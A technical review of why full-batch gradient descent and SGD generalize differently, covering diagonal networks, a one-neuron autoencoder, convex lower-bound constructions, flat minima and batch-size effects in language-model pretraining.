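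A small problem from *Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows the effect. The two training examples have inputs (√2, 0, 1) and (0, √2, 1), and both have target B. The sparse solution uses only the third input, with a coefficient of B. The spread-out solution uses only the first two inputs, each with a coefficient of B/√2. All other interpolating solutions lie on the line through these two. For B = 1 and very small steps, the formula gives the following coefficients.

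| Initial scale α | First and second coefficients | Third coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

As α shrinks, training approaches the interpolating solution with the smallest sum of |βᵢ|. That sum is B for the sparse solution and 1.41B for the spread-out one. Solutions with a small sum usually have few nonzero coefficients, so small initial weights suit a sparse target.

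### How larger steps change the initial scale

A step of ordinary size replaces uᵢ with uᵢ − zᵢvᵢ and vᵢ with vᵢ − zᵢuᵢ, where zᵢ is η times the gradient of the batch loss with respect to βᵢ. Squaring the new weights and subtracting gives

new (uᵢ² − vᵢ²) = (1 − zᵢ²)(uᵢ² − vᵢ²).

The quantity that very small steps leave constant now shrinks at every step, as long as zᵢ is not too large. Even and colleagues proved that if training converges, it ends at almost the same solution that very small steps would reach from a different starting point. In that starting point, each coefficient has its own effective initial scale αᵢ, with

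αᵢ² = α² × the product of |1 − zᵢ²| over all steps.

When the zᵢ are small, log(α²/αᵢ²) is roughly the sum of the zᵢ², which is η² times the accumulated squared gradients. Even and colleagues call this logarithm the gain.

A coefficient with a lower effective scale needs a larger push to reach the same size, which makes it easier for other coefficients to grow in its place. When all the scales are small, training approximately minimizes the weighted sum

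Σ ln(1/αᵢ)|βᵢ|.

If every scale shrinks by the same factor, the sparse solution keeps its advantage and training gets closer to it. But if the scales of the relevant coefficients shrink the most, the weighted sum penalizes the coefficients that should be large.

In the small problem, suppose training divides all three scales by 6, from 0.1 to 0.017. The weighted sum is then 4.09B for the sparse solution and 5.79B for the spread-out one. If training instead divides the third scale by 36 and the other two by 6, the weighted sum for the sparse solution is 5.89B, and the spread-out solution now has the smaller sum.

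### Why GD penalizes the relevant inputs

At the start of training, the gradient of one example with respect to βᵢ is −xᵢ times that example's target. An irrelevant input is independent of the target, so this product is positive for some examples and negative for others, and its average is nearly zero. For a relevant input, the average is close to minus the true coefficient. GD uses these averages, so its gradients are large mainly for the relevant coefficients. SGD with single examples uses each example's gradient without averaging, so all the coefficients accumulate sizable squared gradients.

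With 20 examples and three relevant coefficients equal to 1, the expected squared gradient at the first step of GD is 1.2 for a relevant coefficient and 0.15 for an irrelevant one, a ratio of 8. For SGD with a batch size of 1, the values are 5 and 3, a ratio of 1.7.

More generally, with n examples and s relevant coefficients of 1, the ratio is (n + s + 1)/s for GD and (s + 2)/s for SGD. With 20 examples, GD's ratio is 2.4 if 15 inputs are relevant and 22 if only one is. GD's penalty therefore becomes more uneven as the target becomes sparser, which is a reason to expect a wider gap between GD and SGD on sparser targets. Even and colleagues did not test this prediction, but they observed that the first few steps largely determine how the gain is distributed over the coefficients.

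The test losses followed the same pattern. With small steps, GD and SGD reached nearly the same solution. As the step size increased towards the largest value at which training converged, SGD's test loss fell while GD's rose. The linear scaling rule, which raises the step size η in proportion to the batch size b, would not help GD much here. It keeps the total gain about the same, because the total depends on η/b, but under GD the gain is still concentrated on the relevant coefficients.

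GD's penalty is largest at the edge of stability. GD first moves towards the sparse solution. If the loss there is too sharp for the step size, the relevant coefficients begin to oscillate, while the irrelevant ones hardly move because both of their weights are close to zero. Each oscillation further lowers the effective scales of the relevant coefficients. These coefficients shrink and others grow to make up for them, until the sharpness is below 2/η. Even and colleagues explain this only informally, since their convergence proof covers only smaller steps. When they ran SGD close to its own limit, all the coefficients fluctuated and SGD recovered the sparse solution.

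Small steps avoid most of this penalty in full-batch training, though SGD with large steps still does better. The penalty also depends on the inputs averaging zero. When Even and colleagues gave every input a mean of 5, large steps helped GD about as much as SGD. The products of input and target then no longer cancel for the irrelevant coefficients, so GD's gradients are large for all of them. If only the relevant inputs have a non-zero mean, the theory predicts that large steps will hurt GD again.

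### Flat by the largest eigenvalue or by the trace

Whether GD's solution counts as sharp depends on the measure. In the small problem, the sparse solution is sharper than the spread-out one by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (2B versus 1.41B) but flatter by the trace (2B versus 2.83B).

The stability limit of 2/η applies to the largest eigenvalue for GD and to the trace for SGD with single examples, by Wu and Su's condition. With B = 3.1, these limits give the largest stable step size for each solution.

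| Training | Sparse solution | Spread-out solution |
|---|---|---|
| GD | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| SGD, one example per step | 0.32 | 0.23 |

A step size of 0.4 rules out the sparse solution for GD but not the spread-out one. For SGD, a step size of 0.3 has the opposite effect. None of the papers makes this calculation, but their experiments agree with it. Sanyal and colleagues ran GD on this problem and got a sparser solution with a step size of 0.3 than with 0.4. In the main problem of Even and colleagues, larger steps lowered the largest eigenvalue under GD and the trace under SGD.

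In this model, GD with large steps does worse on new data even though its solution is *flatter* when sharpness is measured by the largest eigenvalue. The sharp-minima explanation works only if sharpness is measured by the trace, and only because the trace is roughly proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ|.

### A second effect of large steps

Sanyal and colleagues confirmed that the gain penalizes the relevant coefficients under GD, but they also found that a second correction in the theorem of Even and colleagues can offset this effect when the steps are large. Even and colleagues had treated this correction as negligible. Sanyal and colleagues named it the drift.

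For zᵢ between −1 and 1, one step adds −ln(1 − zᵢ²) to the gain, which is about zᵢ², and

ln((1 + zᵢ)/(1 − zᵢ)) − 2zᵢ

to the drift, which is about ⅔zᵢ³. Squaring removes the sign of the gradient, but cubing keeps it. The drift therefore lowers the cost of a coefficient if the gradients keep pushing that coefficient in the direction it has to go. For such a coefficient, it offsets about 7 per cent of the gain when zᵢ has a size of 0.1, 34 per cent at 0.5 and 69 per cent at 0.9.

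Early in training, the gradients tend to keep the same sign, so the drift builds up. At the edge of stability, they change sign at almost every step, so successive contributions to the drift nearly cancel while the gain continues to grow.

On the small problem, with B = 3.1 and a step size of 0.3, the gain from the first step of GD adds about 1.00B to the cost of the sparse solution and 0.40B to the cost of the spread-out one, a difference of 0.60B. Including the drift reduces the difference to about 0.06B. This helps explain why GD still reached a fairly sparse solution at that step size.

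Another of their experiments limits the account more seriously, because it shows that large steps do not always help SGD, even in this model. It used 48 examples with 768 inputs, of which only four were relevant, so the target was sparser than in the earlier work and there were far fewer examples relative to the number of inputs. With a step size of 0.35 for the first 500 epochs and 0.05 afterwards, neither GD nor SGD with batches of 12 recovered the true coefficients accurately. According to their calculations, very small steps would have led to the sparsest solution.

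Sanyal and colleagues then changed the GD update to control the gain directly. In their version, the factor that multiplies uᵢ² − vᵢ² at each step is

(1 + zᵢ² + zᵢ⁴)/M,

where M is the largest value of 1 + zⱼ² + zⱼ⁴ over all the coefficients. The coefficient with the largest gradient loses none of its effective scale in that step, and those with the smallest gradients lose the most. On the problem with 768 inputs, this method came much closer to the true coefficients than either GD or SGD. The result is good evidence that the uneven gain does harm recovery, since correcting it directly helped without relying on smaller batches.

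### Image networks trained with larger steps

The trade-off between flatness and a small sum also appears in neural networks. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Fojtík, Matveev and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of small image network with full-batch GD at many step sizes. Below a critical step size, the final sharpness and the sum of the absolute weights hardly depended on the step size. Above it, the sharpness fell and the sum rose as the step size increased, much as in the diagonal network. The critical step size was about 2 divided by the highest sharpness that training with very small steps would reach.

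In these networks, however, step sizes above the critical value always lowered the test error, and in some cases an intermediate step size gave the best result. This confirms the trade-off and limits the conclusion about test error, because these image tasks were not chosen to have sparse targets.

Fojtík and colleagues also analyzed a diagonal network trained on a single example, with a target that depends equally on every input. Suppose the example has inputs 2 and 1 and the true coefficients are both 1, so the target is 3. The solution with the smallest sum of coefficients is (1.5, 0), and the flattest is (0, 3). Their expected squared errors on new examples with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1 are 1.25 and 5. The true coefficients also fit the example, and their sum and sharpness lie between those of the other two solutions. For a target like this one, minimizing either the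 sum or the sharpness therefore doesn't recover the true coefficients.

### One neuron and two examples

In the other model, GD and SGD reach different solutions even with small steps. *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning* (Ghosh, Ha and colleagues, 2023) studies an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. This one has a single neuron with weights w. It reduces the input x to one number, w·x, and outputs that number times w. The loss on an example is half the squared distance between its input and output. The training examples have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

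Suppose there are two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A single neuron cannot reproduce both. The total loss on the two examples is at least ½, and every w of length 1 reaches this minimum, so the best solutions form a circle. If w = (1, 0), the network copies the first example and outputs zero for the second. If w lies between the two examples, it partially reproduces both.

Ghosh and colleagues started both methods at w = (0.1, 0.08) with a step size of ¼. (In their version, a step adds up the gradients of the examples instead of averaging them.) Under GD, each step multiplies both weights by the same factor,

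1 + η(2 − 2‖w‖²).

The first factor is 1.49, so the weights become (0.149, 0.119). The first weight stays 1.25 times the second throughout training, so w keeps its starting direction while its length grows to 1. GD therefore ends at about (0.78, 0.62), a blend of both examples.

This equal scaling is the symmetry that mini-batches break. When SGD uses only the first example, it multiplies the first weight by

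1 + η(2 − w₁² − ‖w‖²)

and the second by 1 − ηw₁². The ratio w₁/w₂ goes up. Using only the second example lowers it. At (0.78, 0.62), the first example multiplies the ratio by 1.295 and the second multiplies it by 0.783. The product of these two numbers is 1.014, so the weight that is already larger has a slight advantage.

For any w of length 1, the product is

(1 − η²w₂⁴)/(1 − η²w₁⁴),

which is greater than 1 whenever the first weight is the larger one. The two examples cancel to first order in η, and the bias comes from the second-order terms, as it did in the gradient penalty of Smith and colleagues. The bias grows as the weights become more unequal. With a step size of ¼, the product approaches 1.07 as the smaller weight approaches zero.

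Chance can put the other example ahead temporarily. Ghosh and colleagues proved that SGD ends, with probability 1, at a single example or its negative if the starting weights have length below 1 and the step size is at most 1/5. The proof treats the logarithm of the ratio between the largest weight and the sum of the others as a random walk, and shows that once this logarithm is large, it increases on average. In their demonstration, SGD also ended at a single example, with a step size slightly above 1/5.

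The theorem holds for every batch size smaller than the full dataset, so leaving one example out of each step is enough to change the final solution completely. Reaching that solution can take much longer with some batch sizes than with others, and a practical run with large batches might therefore stop while its solution is still a blend.

GD can stay at a blend, but SGD with a fixed step size cannot, because it can stop only where every mini-batch gradient is zero. When w has length 1, each example's gradient has length w₁w₂. At (0.78, 0.62), this length is 0.49, but the two gradients point in opposite directions and cancel in the full batch. At (1, 0), both gradients are zero.

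This does not require randomness. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that alternating between two examples in a fixed order leads to the first one used if the starting weights favor it or are equal. Geiping and colleagues had likewise recovered much of the benefit of small batches using fixed blocks of photographs.

### Sharper, sparser and no more accurate

Ghosh and colleagues then added a ReLU to the neuron and compared the curvature at the GD and SGD solutions. With two examples, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2 at both solutions. The trace is 2 at the GD solution and 2.25 at the SGD solution, so the smaller batch gives the sharper minimum as measured by the trace.

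The extra 0.25 comes from the kink in the ReLU. At w = (1, 0), making the second weight slightly negative switches the neuron off for the second example, so the curvature is 0 on that side and ½ on the other. Ghosh and colleagues use the average. Without the ReLU, the two traces are equal in this example, so the difference depends on how one defines curvature at a kink. But the difference remains in larger problems. When the numbers of examples and dimensions are equal and large, Ghosh and colleagues' formulas give a trace of about ½ for SGD and ¼ for GD.

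Whether SGD's solution is flatter than GD's depends on the model and the measure of sharpness. Measured by the trace, SGD's solution is flatter in the diagonal network with large steps and sharper in the ReLU autoencoder. Measured by the largest eigenvalue, it is sharper in the diagonal network and no different in the autoencoder. SGD's solution is sparser in both models, but "sparse" means few non-zero coefficients in the diagonal network and a combination of few training examples in the autoencoder.

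Only the diagonal network provides evidence that full-batch training does worse on new data. Ghosh and colleagues did not measure test error, and the autoencoder gives little reason to expect a difference. If new examples came from the same directions in equal shares, every solution on the circle would have the same average loss, including those GD and SGD find. SGD's solution depends more on the data and less on the starting weights, which might help if another network used the neuron's output for a different task, but Ghosh and colleagues did not test this.

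The autoencoder's data are also extremely sparse in the sense that features are rare. In the two-input case, each input is present in only one example. Ghosh and colleagues did not compare these data with a denser set, so the model cannot show whether rare features increase the difference between GD and SGD.

### Sparse features in deep networks

In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) trained a diagonal network on 80 examples with 200 inputs, 20 of which were relevant. SGD did better the longer it kept a large step size before reducing it. While the steps were large, the training loss stopped falling at about 0.03, but the number of non-zero coefficients continued to drop. GD with large steps did not generally reach the sparsest solution.

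In their explanation, SGD behaves like GD with random errors added to the labels, and the size of these errors depends on the current training loss. Large steps keep the loss from falling, which keeps the noise strong. In a diagonal network, the noise on one weight of a pair is proportional to the other weight, so over time it shrinks pairs that aren't needed to fit the data. When the step size later falls, SGD fits the data with the remaining coefficients.

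They found a similar pattern in DenseNets, deep convolutional networks for images, trained with batches of 256. They measured the average share of a layer's features that were active for an image, counting features as one if they almost always rose and fell together. Near the end of the network, this share was typically 50 to 60 per cent after training with small steps and 10 to 20 per cent with larger ones. On CIFAR-100, in runs without momentum or data augmentation, test error was 60 per cent with small steps and 35 per cent with large ones.

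These experiments varied the step size, not the batch size. In theory a smaller batch should act much like a larger step, but the DenseNet runs do not test that. Andriushchenko and colleagues also leave open whether the sparser features caused the lower test error.

One reason to be cautious about that link is that, according to their analysis, the noise in a ReLU network favors neurons that are active on as few training examples as possible. Such neurons memorized label noise in the experiments on the sphere, and a network full of them would also score as very sparse on this measure.

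## Convex problems with more dimensions than examples

Full-batch training can do far worse than SGD on some convex problems with more dimensions than examples, an extreme form of thin coverage. In the sharp-minima explanation, the loss has many separate basins, some of them bad places to end up, but a convex loss has no separate basins. Its value halfway between two settings of the weights is never higher than the average of its values at those settings, so all its minima form one connected set.

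The proofs use a framework called stochastic convex optimisation. Each example gives a loss that is convex in the d weights w and whose slope never exceeds a fixed limit, here 1. The weights must stay within distance 1 of the origin, and a step that would leave this ball ends at the nearest point inside it. The aim is to use n random examples to find weights with a low expected loss F(w), the average loss over every example the data source could produce. The excess loss is F(w) minus the lowest value of F in the ball.

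### Why one pass of SGD is safe

A short calculation shows what protects SGD. Let w* be the weights with the lowest expected loss and g the gradient for the current example. After one step, the squared distance to w* is

‖w − ηg − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² − 2ηg·(w − w*) + η²‖g‖².

During the first pass every example is new, so it cannot have influenced the current weights. Averaged over all possible examples, g is then the gradient of F itself, and convexity makes the average of g·(w − w*) at least as large as the excess loss. Each step therefore lowers the squared distance, on average, by at least 2η times the excess loss, minus η². The squared distance starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so over T steps the average excess loss is at most

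1/(2ηT) + η/2.

With one step per example and η = 1/√n, this limit is 1/√n. For 10,000 examples it is 0.01, however many dimensions there are. Because F is convex, the average of the weights over the run does at least as well.

GD satisfies the same inequality with the training loss in place of F, so it fits the training set in no more steps. But after the first step, its weights depend on all the examples, and the training gradient at those weights can differ greatly from the gradient of F.

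Large batches of new examples are safe for the same reason as single ones. However, one pass over n examples in batches of b takes only n/b steps, which weakens the guarantee to √(b/n). With 10,000 examples and batches of 100, the guarantee is 0.1. Taking more steps with batches of this size requires reusing examples.

### Features that no example contains

Suppose each feature is on in a random half of all examples, independently of the others. In a sample of ten examples, the chance that a given feature is off in all ten is 1/2¹⁰, or one in 1,024. With 10,240 features, about ten are off in the whole sample.

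Let the loss on an example be the sum of wₖ² over the features that are on. The best weights are all zero. If feature k is never on in the training set, the training loss does not depend on wₖ, but a non-zero wₖ adds ½wₖ² to the average loss on new examples.

GD would stay at zero on this loss if it started there. In *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, Amir, Koren and Livni (2021) added two terms that move it away from zero. One is a slope along every weight. Each example contributes −γ to the slope if the weight's feature is off and +nγ if it is on, where γ is tiny and n is the number of examples. With ten examples, the average slope is −γ for a feature that is never on, (10γ − 9γ)/10 = +0.1γ for a feature that is on once, and larger for features that are on more often. GD's first step therefore makes the weights of the ten features that are never on slightly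 positive and all the others slightly negative.

The other term is the largest of the weights, or zero if none is positive. Its gradient has length 1 whenever the largest weight is positive, however small, so each of the next steps moves a different unseen weight from just above zero to about −η. With η = 1/√10, or about 0.32, ten steps move all ten unseen weights to about −0.32. The training loss is still almost zero, but the expected loss on new examples is ½ × 10 × 0.1 = 0.5.

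SGD cannot single out these ten features during its first pass. After one example, about 5,120 features have never been on, and only ten of them will stay off in the remaining nine examples. If SGD moves the wrong weight away from zero, the next example has a 50% chance of containing that feature, which would pull the weight back toward zero.

The harmful movement is along directions in which the training loss is almost perfectly flat only because no example covers them, so sharpness does not contribute to this failure. The good solution, with all weights at zero, lies at the kink where the largest-weight term begins to rise.

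### The cost in steps

For a refined version of this loss, Amir and colleagues proved that the excess loss of GD is at least proportional to

η√T + 1/(ηT),

up to a fixed ceiling. The 1/(ηT) term reflects training that has not gone far enough, and the η√T term is the overfitting along unseen directions. The best compromise is a step size of about T^(−3/4), which leaves an excess loss of about T^(−1/4). To reach an excess loss of ε, GD therefore needs about 1/ε⁴ steps, while SGD needs about 1/ε².

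Ignoring constant factors, SGD needs 10,000 steps to reach an excess loss of 0.01, and GD needs 100 million. Each GD step also uses every example, so with 10,000 examples GD computes a trillion single-example gradients, while SGD computes 10,000. With n examples, GD reaches a low excess loss if it takes n² steps with an unusually small step size of n^(−3/2). With the more natural n steps and step size of 1/√n, it fits the training data but can have a large excess loss.

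In *Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)*, Amir, Carmon and colleagues (2021) extended the lower limit of 1/ε⁴ steps to every method that uses only the gradient and value of the full training loss. The limit still applies when such a method uses momentum, adaptive step sizes, added random noise or penalties chosen without looking at the data. They note that the full-batch recipe of Geiping and colleagues is outside this class because its gradient penalty uses the gradients of small blocks of photographs.

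### How many dimensions it takes

The construction with separate features needs at least 2ⁿ dimensions for n training examples, so 100 examples would require more than 10³⁰ dimensions. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, 2024) reduced this to about n² dimensions. This means that in d dimensions, GD can fail unless it has at least about √d examples.

They built on an earlier idea by Vitaly Feldman, which replaces features with directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A space with a fixed multiple of n dimensions has room for exponentially many of these. Each example contains a random half of the directions, and its loss is the larger of ½ and the biggest dot product between w and any direction it contains. With so many directions, there is a good chance that some direction u appears in none of the training examples. The training loss at w = u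 is then ½, because the dot product of u with every other direction is at most ⅛. But a new example contains u half the time and then has a loss of 1, so the expected loss at w = u is ¾, compared with ½ at w = 0.

To reach such a solution, GD needs information about the whole training set, which one full-batch step can provide. In the construction, each example changes its own small group of weights during the first step, so those weights then record which examples are in the set. Another term in the loss turns this record into a gradient along u. The loss is differentiable everywhere, so unlike the earlier proofs, this one does not depend on choosing a convenient gradient at a kink.

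Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, closed the remaining gap. With a step size of 1/√T and up to about n^1.5 steps, the worst-case excess loss of GD is about

d/n + 1/√n,

ignoring constants and logarithms. This is no better than the guarantee for a method that picks an arbitrary minimum of the training loss. With 10,000 examples, 1/√n is 0.01. The term d/n is also 0.01 in 100 dimensions, but it is 0.1 in 1,000 dimensions and 1 in 10,000. One pass of SGD stays at about 0.01 throughout. In the worst case, then, thinner coverage does widen the gap between full-batch training and SGD.

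### Training for longer

In all these problems, some minima of the training loss are good, and GD fails by moving to a bad one. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) constructs a problem with 6n dimensions in which the training loss has a single minimum, and that minimum is likely to be bad. Any weights whose training loss is within about n^(−1.5) of the lowest possible value are bad too. For 10,000 examples, that margin is about one millionth.

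They also derived a new lower limit on the excess loss of GD, proportional to

√(ηT/n^1.5).

The older η√T term allows GD to train for any number of steps T if the step size η is small enough. The new limit depends on the product ηT, so halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves it unchanged. Once ηT reaches about n^1.5, the excess loss can be as large as a constant. The best known upper limit is about η√T + ηT/n, so the exact rate of overfitting is still uncertain.

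In this result, the failure comes more from fitting the data closely than from using full batches. SGD would also fail on the problem with a single bad minimum if it trained long enough to fit the data that closely. It does well after one pass because it stops long before then.

### Losses built to fail

These theorems show that for any number of examples there is some convex problem on which GD does badly, but not that it does badly on typical problems. The losses contain terms added only to steer GD towards directions that the training set misses, and nobody has shown that the loss of an ordinary neural network has a similar effect.

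The proven harm can also be tiny. The excess loss that Livni's theorem establishes never exceeds about 0.000007, even with more than a thousand times as many dimensions as examples. The 2021 theorem has a larger constant, about 0.02, but requires exponentially many dimensions. The true excess loss may be larger than either figure, since the proofs are designed to establish the right rate, not good constants.

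According to Amir and colleagues, the choice of training method cannot matter in this way for regression and general linear models if the guarantee has to hold for every source of data. For these problems, any dataset large enough to guarantee learning also ensures that every minimum of the training loss has a nearly minimal expected loss.

Still, the weakness that these constructions exploit also occurs without a specially built term in the loss, as when GD memorized noise in the ReLU networks trained on a sphere.

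### Flat solutions in smooth problems

Most of these failures depend on a gradient that changes abruptly, as at a kink. A loss is smooth if its gradient changes at a limited rate, which means its curvature is limited. For smooth convex losses, the η√T term disappears and the excess loss of GD is at most about 1/(ηT) + ηT/n. With ηT = √n this is about 2/√n, nearly the same as for one pass of SGD. If some weights fit every example exactly, GD and SGD can both reach an excess loss of about 1/n after n steps. Full-batch training therefore has no disadvantage in either of these worst-case rates.

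In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026) used smooth problems of this kind to test whether flatness guarantees good results. They call a minimum flat if the training loss stays at zero everywhere within a distance ρ of it, a much stronger condition than low curvature.

Their example again has features that are on in a random half of the examples, plus one extra feature that is always on, with weight w₀. The loss is

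½ max(0, √(Σ zₖwₖ² + w₀²) − ρ)²,

where zₖ is 1 if feature k is on and 0 otherwise. Take ρ = 0.5 and suppose that some feature is never on in the training set. Setting its weight to 1 and all the others to zero gives a training loss of zero, which stays at zero if the weights move by up to 0.5 in any direction. But half of all new examples contain the feature, and their loss is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125.

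If w₀ is 0.5 and all the other weights are zero, the loss is zero on every possible example, but any increase in w₀ raises it. This minimum generalizes perfectly and is sharp, though only mildly, since it lies at the edge of the flat region and its curvature is at most 1. Some flat minima also generalize perfectly, such as the one with all weights at zero. The example proves that flatness does not ensure a low test loss, but it does not prove that flat solutions are usually worse.

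Schliserman and colleagues then studied two methods designed to find flat solutions. The first takes gradient steps on the highest training loss within a distance r of the current weights. If r is slightly larger than ρ, this method can converge to a flat minimum with a large excess loss by taking many small steps, each towards the bad solution in a separate group of weights. The second method, SAM, is a faster approximation of the first. It can end at a sharp minimum even when a flat one exists, and it can also have a large excess loss. Ordinary GD and SGD are guaranteed a low excess loss on the same kind of problem.

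These are also worst cases, and they need a number of dimensions exponential in the number of examples. They rule out a general theorem that seeking flatness improves on GD, even for smooth convex losses, but they are consistent with the experiments in which SAM helped.

### After the first pass

The guarantee for SGD covers one pass, but most of the image networks in earlier sections trained for many. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) proved in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that with a step size of 1/√n, which is ideal for one pass, a single additional pass can raise the excess loss from about 1/√n to a constant.

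From the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess loss of SGD is about η√T + 1/(ηT), the same expression as for GD. In the worst-case construction, the weights encode all the examples by the end of the first pass. From the second pass on, the loss can push SGD towards a direction that no example contains. Reshuffling the examples between passes does not prevent this. Drawing every example at random from the whole set only delays it until every example has probably been drawn, which takes about n log n steps, or a little over nine epochs for 10,000 examples.

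In this theory, the important difference between SGD and GD is therefore that SGD uses new examples, and batch size matters only indirectly. After the first pass, an SGD step still takes less computation, because it needs one gradient and a GD step needs n. But the theory gives no reason to expect SGD to generalize better than GD over many epochs. The click-prediction models that overfitted abruptly at the start of their second epoch show a similar pattern, although they were neural networks and the proposed mechanism was different.

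One pass of SGD can do well on new data without fitting the training data well. Schliserman, Sherman and Koren constructed a problem in which it reaches the best possible rate for the expected loss while its *training* loss stays far above the minimum. The generalisation gap is then negative, and the model that did best on new data would look undertrained if judged by its training loss.

Repeated passes are much less dangerous when the loss is smooth. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends earlier guarantees for smooth convex losses to SGD with momentum. These guarantees are based on how much the result changes when one training example changes. A momentum of β weakens them by a factor of 1/(1 − β)^1.5, which is about 32 at the usual β of 0.9.

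In linear regression, more passes can even be necessary. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) compares one pass with many when the number of dimensions is fixed and the dataset is large. After one pass, the excess loss is at least proportional to κσ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the label noise and κ is the highest curvature divided by the lowest. With enough passes and a suitable schedule of step sizes, the excess loss falls to about σ²d/(2n), which does not depend on κ. Rare features make κ large. If a model had only the words "invoice" and "zither" from the earlier example, with no interaction between them, κ would be 0.5/0.002 = 250. One pass can leave the weight for "zither" poorly learned, and further passes correct it.

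## Language models trained repeatedly on the same text

In the worst convex problems, SGD can start to overfit as soon as it begins a second pass over the data. Language model developers have mostly avoided second passes by collecting enough text to train on each passage about once. Good text is now running short, which makes repetition more attractive, and batch size has a different effect when the text repeats.

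### One pass over fresh text

In a single pass over the data, the loss on each batch just before the update is a fair estimate of the loss on new text, so the model has little opportunity to overfit. Batch size could still affect which solution training reaches, because the loss of a neural network is not convex.

*Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights. When the model was trained repeatedly on the same 100 million or so tokens, larger batches lowered the loss on new text faster at first, but the loss then levelled off higher than with smaller batches. When the model never saw the same text twice, larger batches kept the loss lower throughout. The runs had equal numbers of steps, so the larger batches also had the advantage of processing more text.

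A second experiment gives better evidence on whether noise changes the solution. Vyas and colleagues trained the model with 64 sequences per batch for 2,880 steps and then switched to 512. The loss dropped quickly, then followed the same curve as a model trained with 512 sequences from the start, but some steps behind. After a similar switch, the model's predictions differed from a large-batch model's about as much as two large-batch models' predictions differed from each other. In these single-pass runs, noise seems to have slowed training without leading to a different solution.

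### The critical batch size

Choosing a batch size for single-pass training is therefore mostly a matter of efficiency. Let S be the number of steps needed to reach a given loss and E the number of tokens. Researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018 that

(E/E_min − 1)(S/S_min − 1) = 1.

Here S_min is the smallest possible number of steps, which very large batches approach, and E_min is the smallest possible number of tokens, which very small batches approach. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. With B tokens per batch, E equals BS, and the formula becomes

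S = S_min + E_min/B and E = E_min + B·S_min.

Suppose E_min is a billion tokens and S_min is 1,000 steps, which makes the critical batch size a million tokens. Training then takes 11,000 steps and 1.1 billion tokens with a batch of 100,000 tokens, 2,000 steps and 2 billion tokens with a batch of a million, and 1,100 steps and 11 billion tokens with a batch of 10 million. Past the critical size, using extra processors to enlarge the batch saves few steps and takes much more text.

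In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly on OLMo, a family of open language models. They continued training from saved checkpoints for two billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses for smaller ones. The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and leveled off at about 4,096 sequences, or 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Engineers have often used an estimate that takes less compute, the gradient noise scale, the batch size at which the noise in the mini-batch gradient is as large as the gradient itself. For these models, that estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude.

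Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model with a batch that grew from 1,024 to 4,096 sequences. This took 43 per cent fewer steps than a constant batch of 1,024 and gave a slightly lower final loss (2.543 instead of 2.549). A constant batch of 4,096 gave a final loss of 2.551, only about 0.002 higher than the constant batch of 1,024.

The 2018 formula does not fit all current training. Many developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the step size rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls at the end. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss curves for different batch sizes cross during the constant phase. Below a certain loss, the larger batch needs less text, which the formula does not allow. But the experiments used the same step size for every batch size, and noise can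 keep the loss of a small-batch run high until the step size falls. Similarly, in the OLMo runs, the batch of 4,096 had a lower loss than the batch of 1,024 until the final phase, when Merrill and colleagues lowered the step size to zero.

Small batches can also look worse than they are because researchers often leave Adam's β₂ setting unchanged. Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and it multiplies the old average by β₂ at every step. With β₂ = 0.95, a gradient's contribution halves in about 13.5 steps, which cover much less text when the batch is small. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) proposed keeping this half-life constant in tokens. They reran an earlier single-pass experiment in which loss had been lowest at intermediate batch sizes, and with the new rule, batches of 16 and 32 did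 as well as 128 and 256. When they tuned a model with 30 million weights at each batch size from 1 to 4,096, a batch of one sequence gave the best results.

Curvature contributes to the harm from large batches in this setting by slowing training. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) raised the batch size 16-fold partway through a run and measured how far the loss fell behind. They then kept small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions, which removed 35 to 59.5 per cent of the gap over the next 8 per cent of training. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3 per cent. Their explanation is that the best step size grows faster with batch size in some directions than in others, so adjusting it by the same rule in every direction leaves the sharpest ones badly tuned.

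### A billion tokens, up to 112 times

Batch size matters much more when the training text is repeated. Min trained language models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion weights on one billion distinct tokens of filtered web text. For each batch size, Min tuned the step size, the weight decay and the number of epochs, then measured the loss on 100 million other tokens. The table shows the lowest validation loss, with the number of epochs in brackets.

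| Sequences per batch | 153 million weights | 474 million weights | 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | not run | not run | 3.017 (20) |
| 32 | 3.350 (88) | 3.113 (32) | 3.001 (20) |
| 64 | 3.332 (112) | 3.093 (32) | 2.977 (20) |
| 128 | 3.341 (72) | 3.101 (40) | 2.998 (16) |
| 256 | 3.360 (48) | 3.102 (32) | 3.037 (12) |
| 512 | 3.416 (40) | 3.136 (24) | 3.124 (8) |

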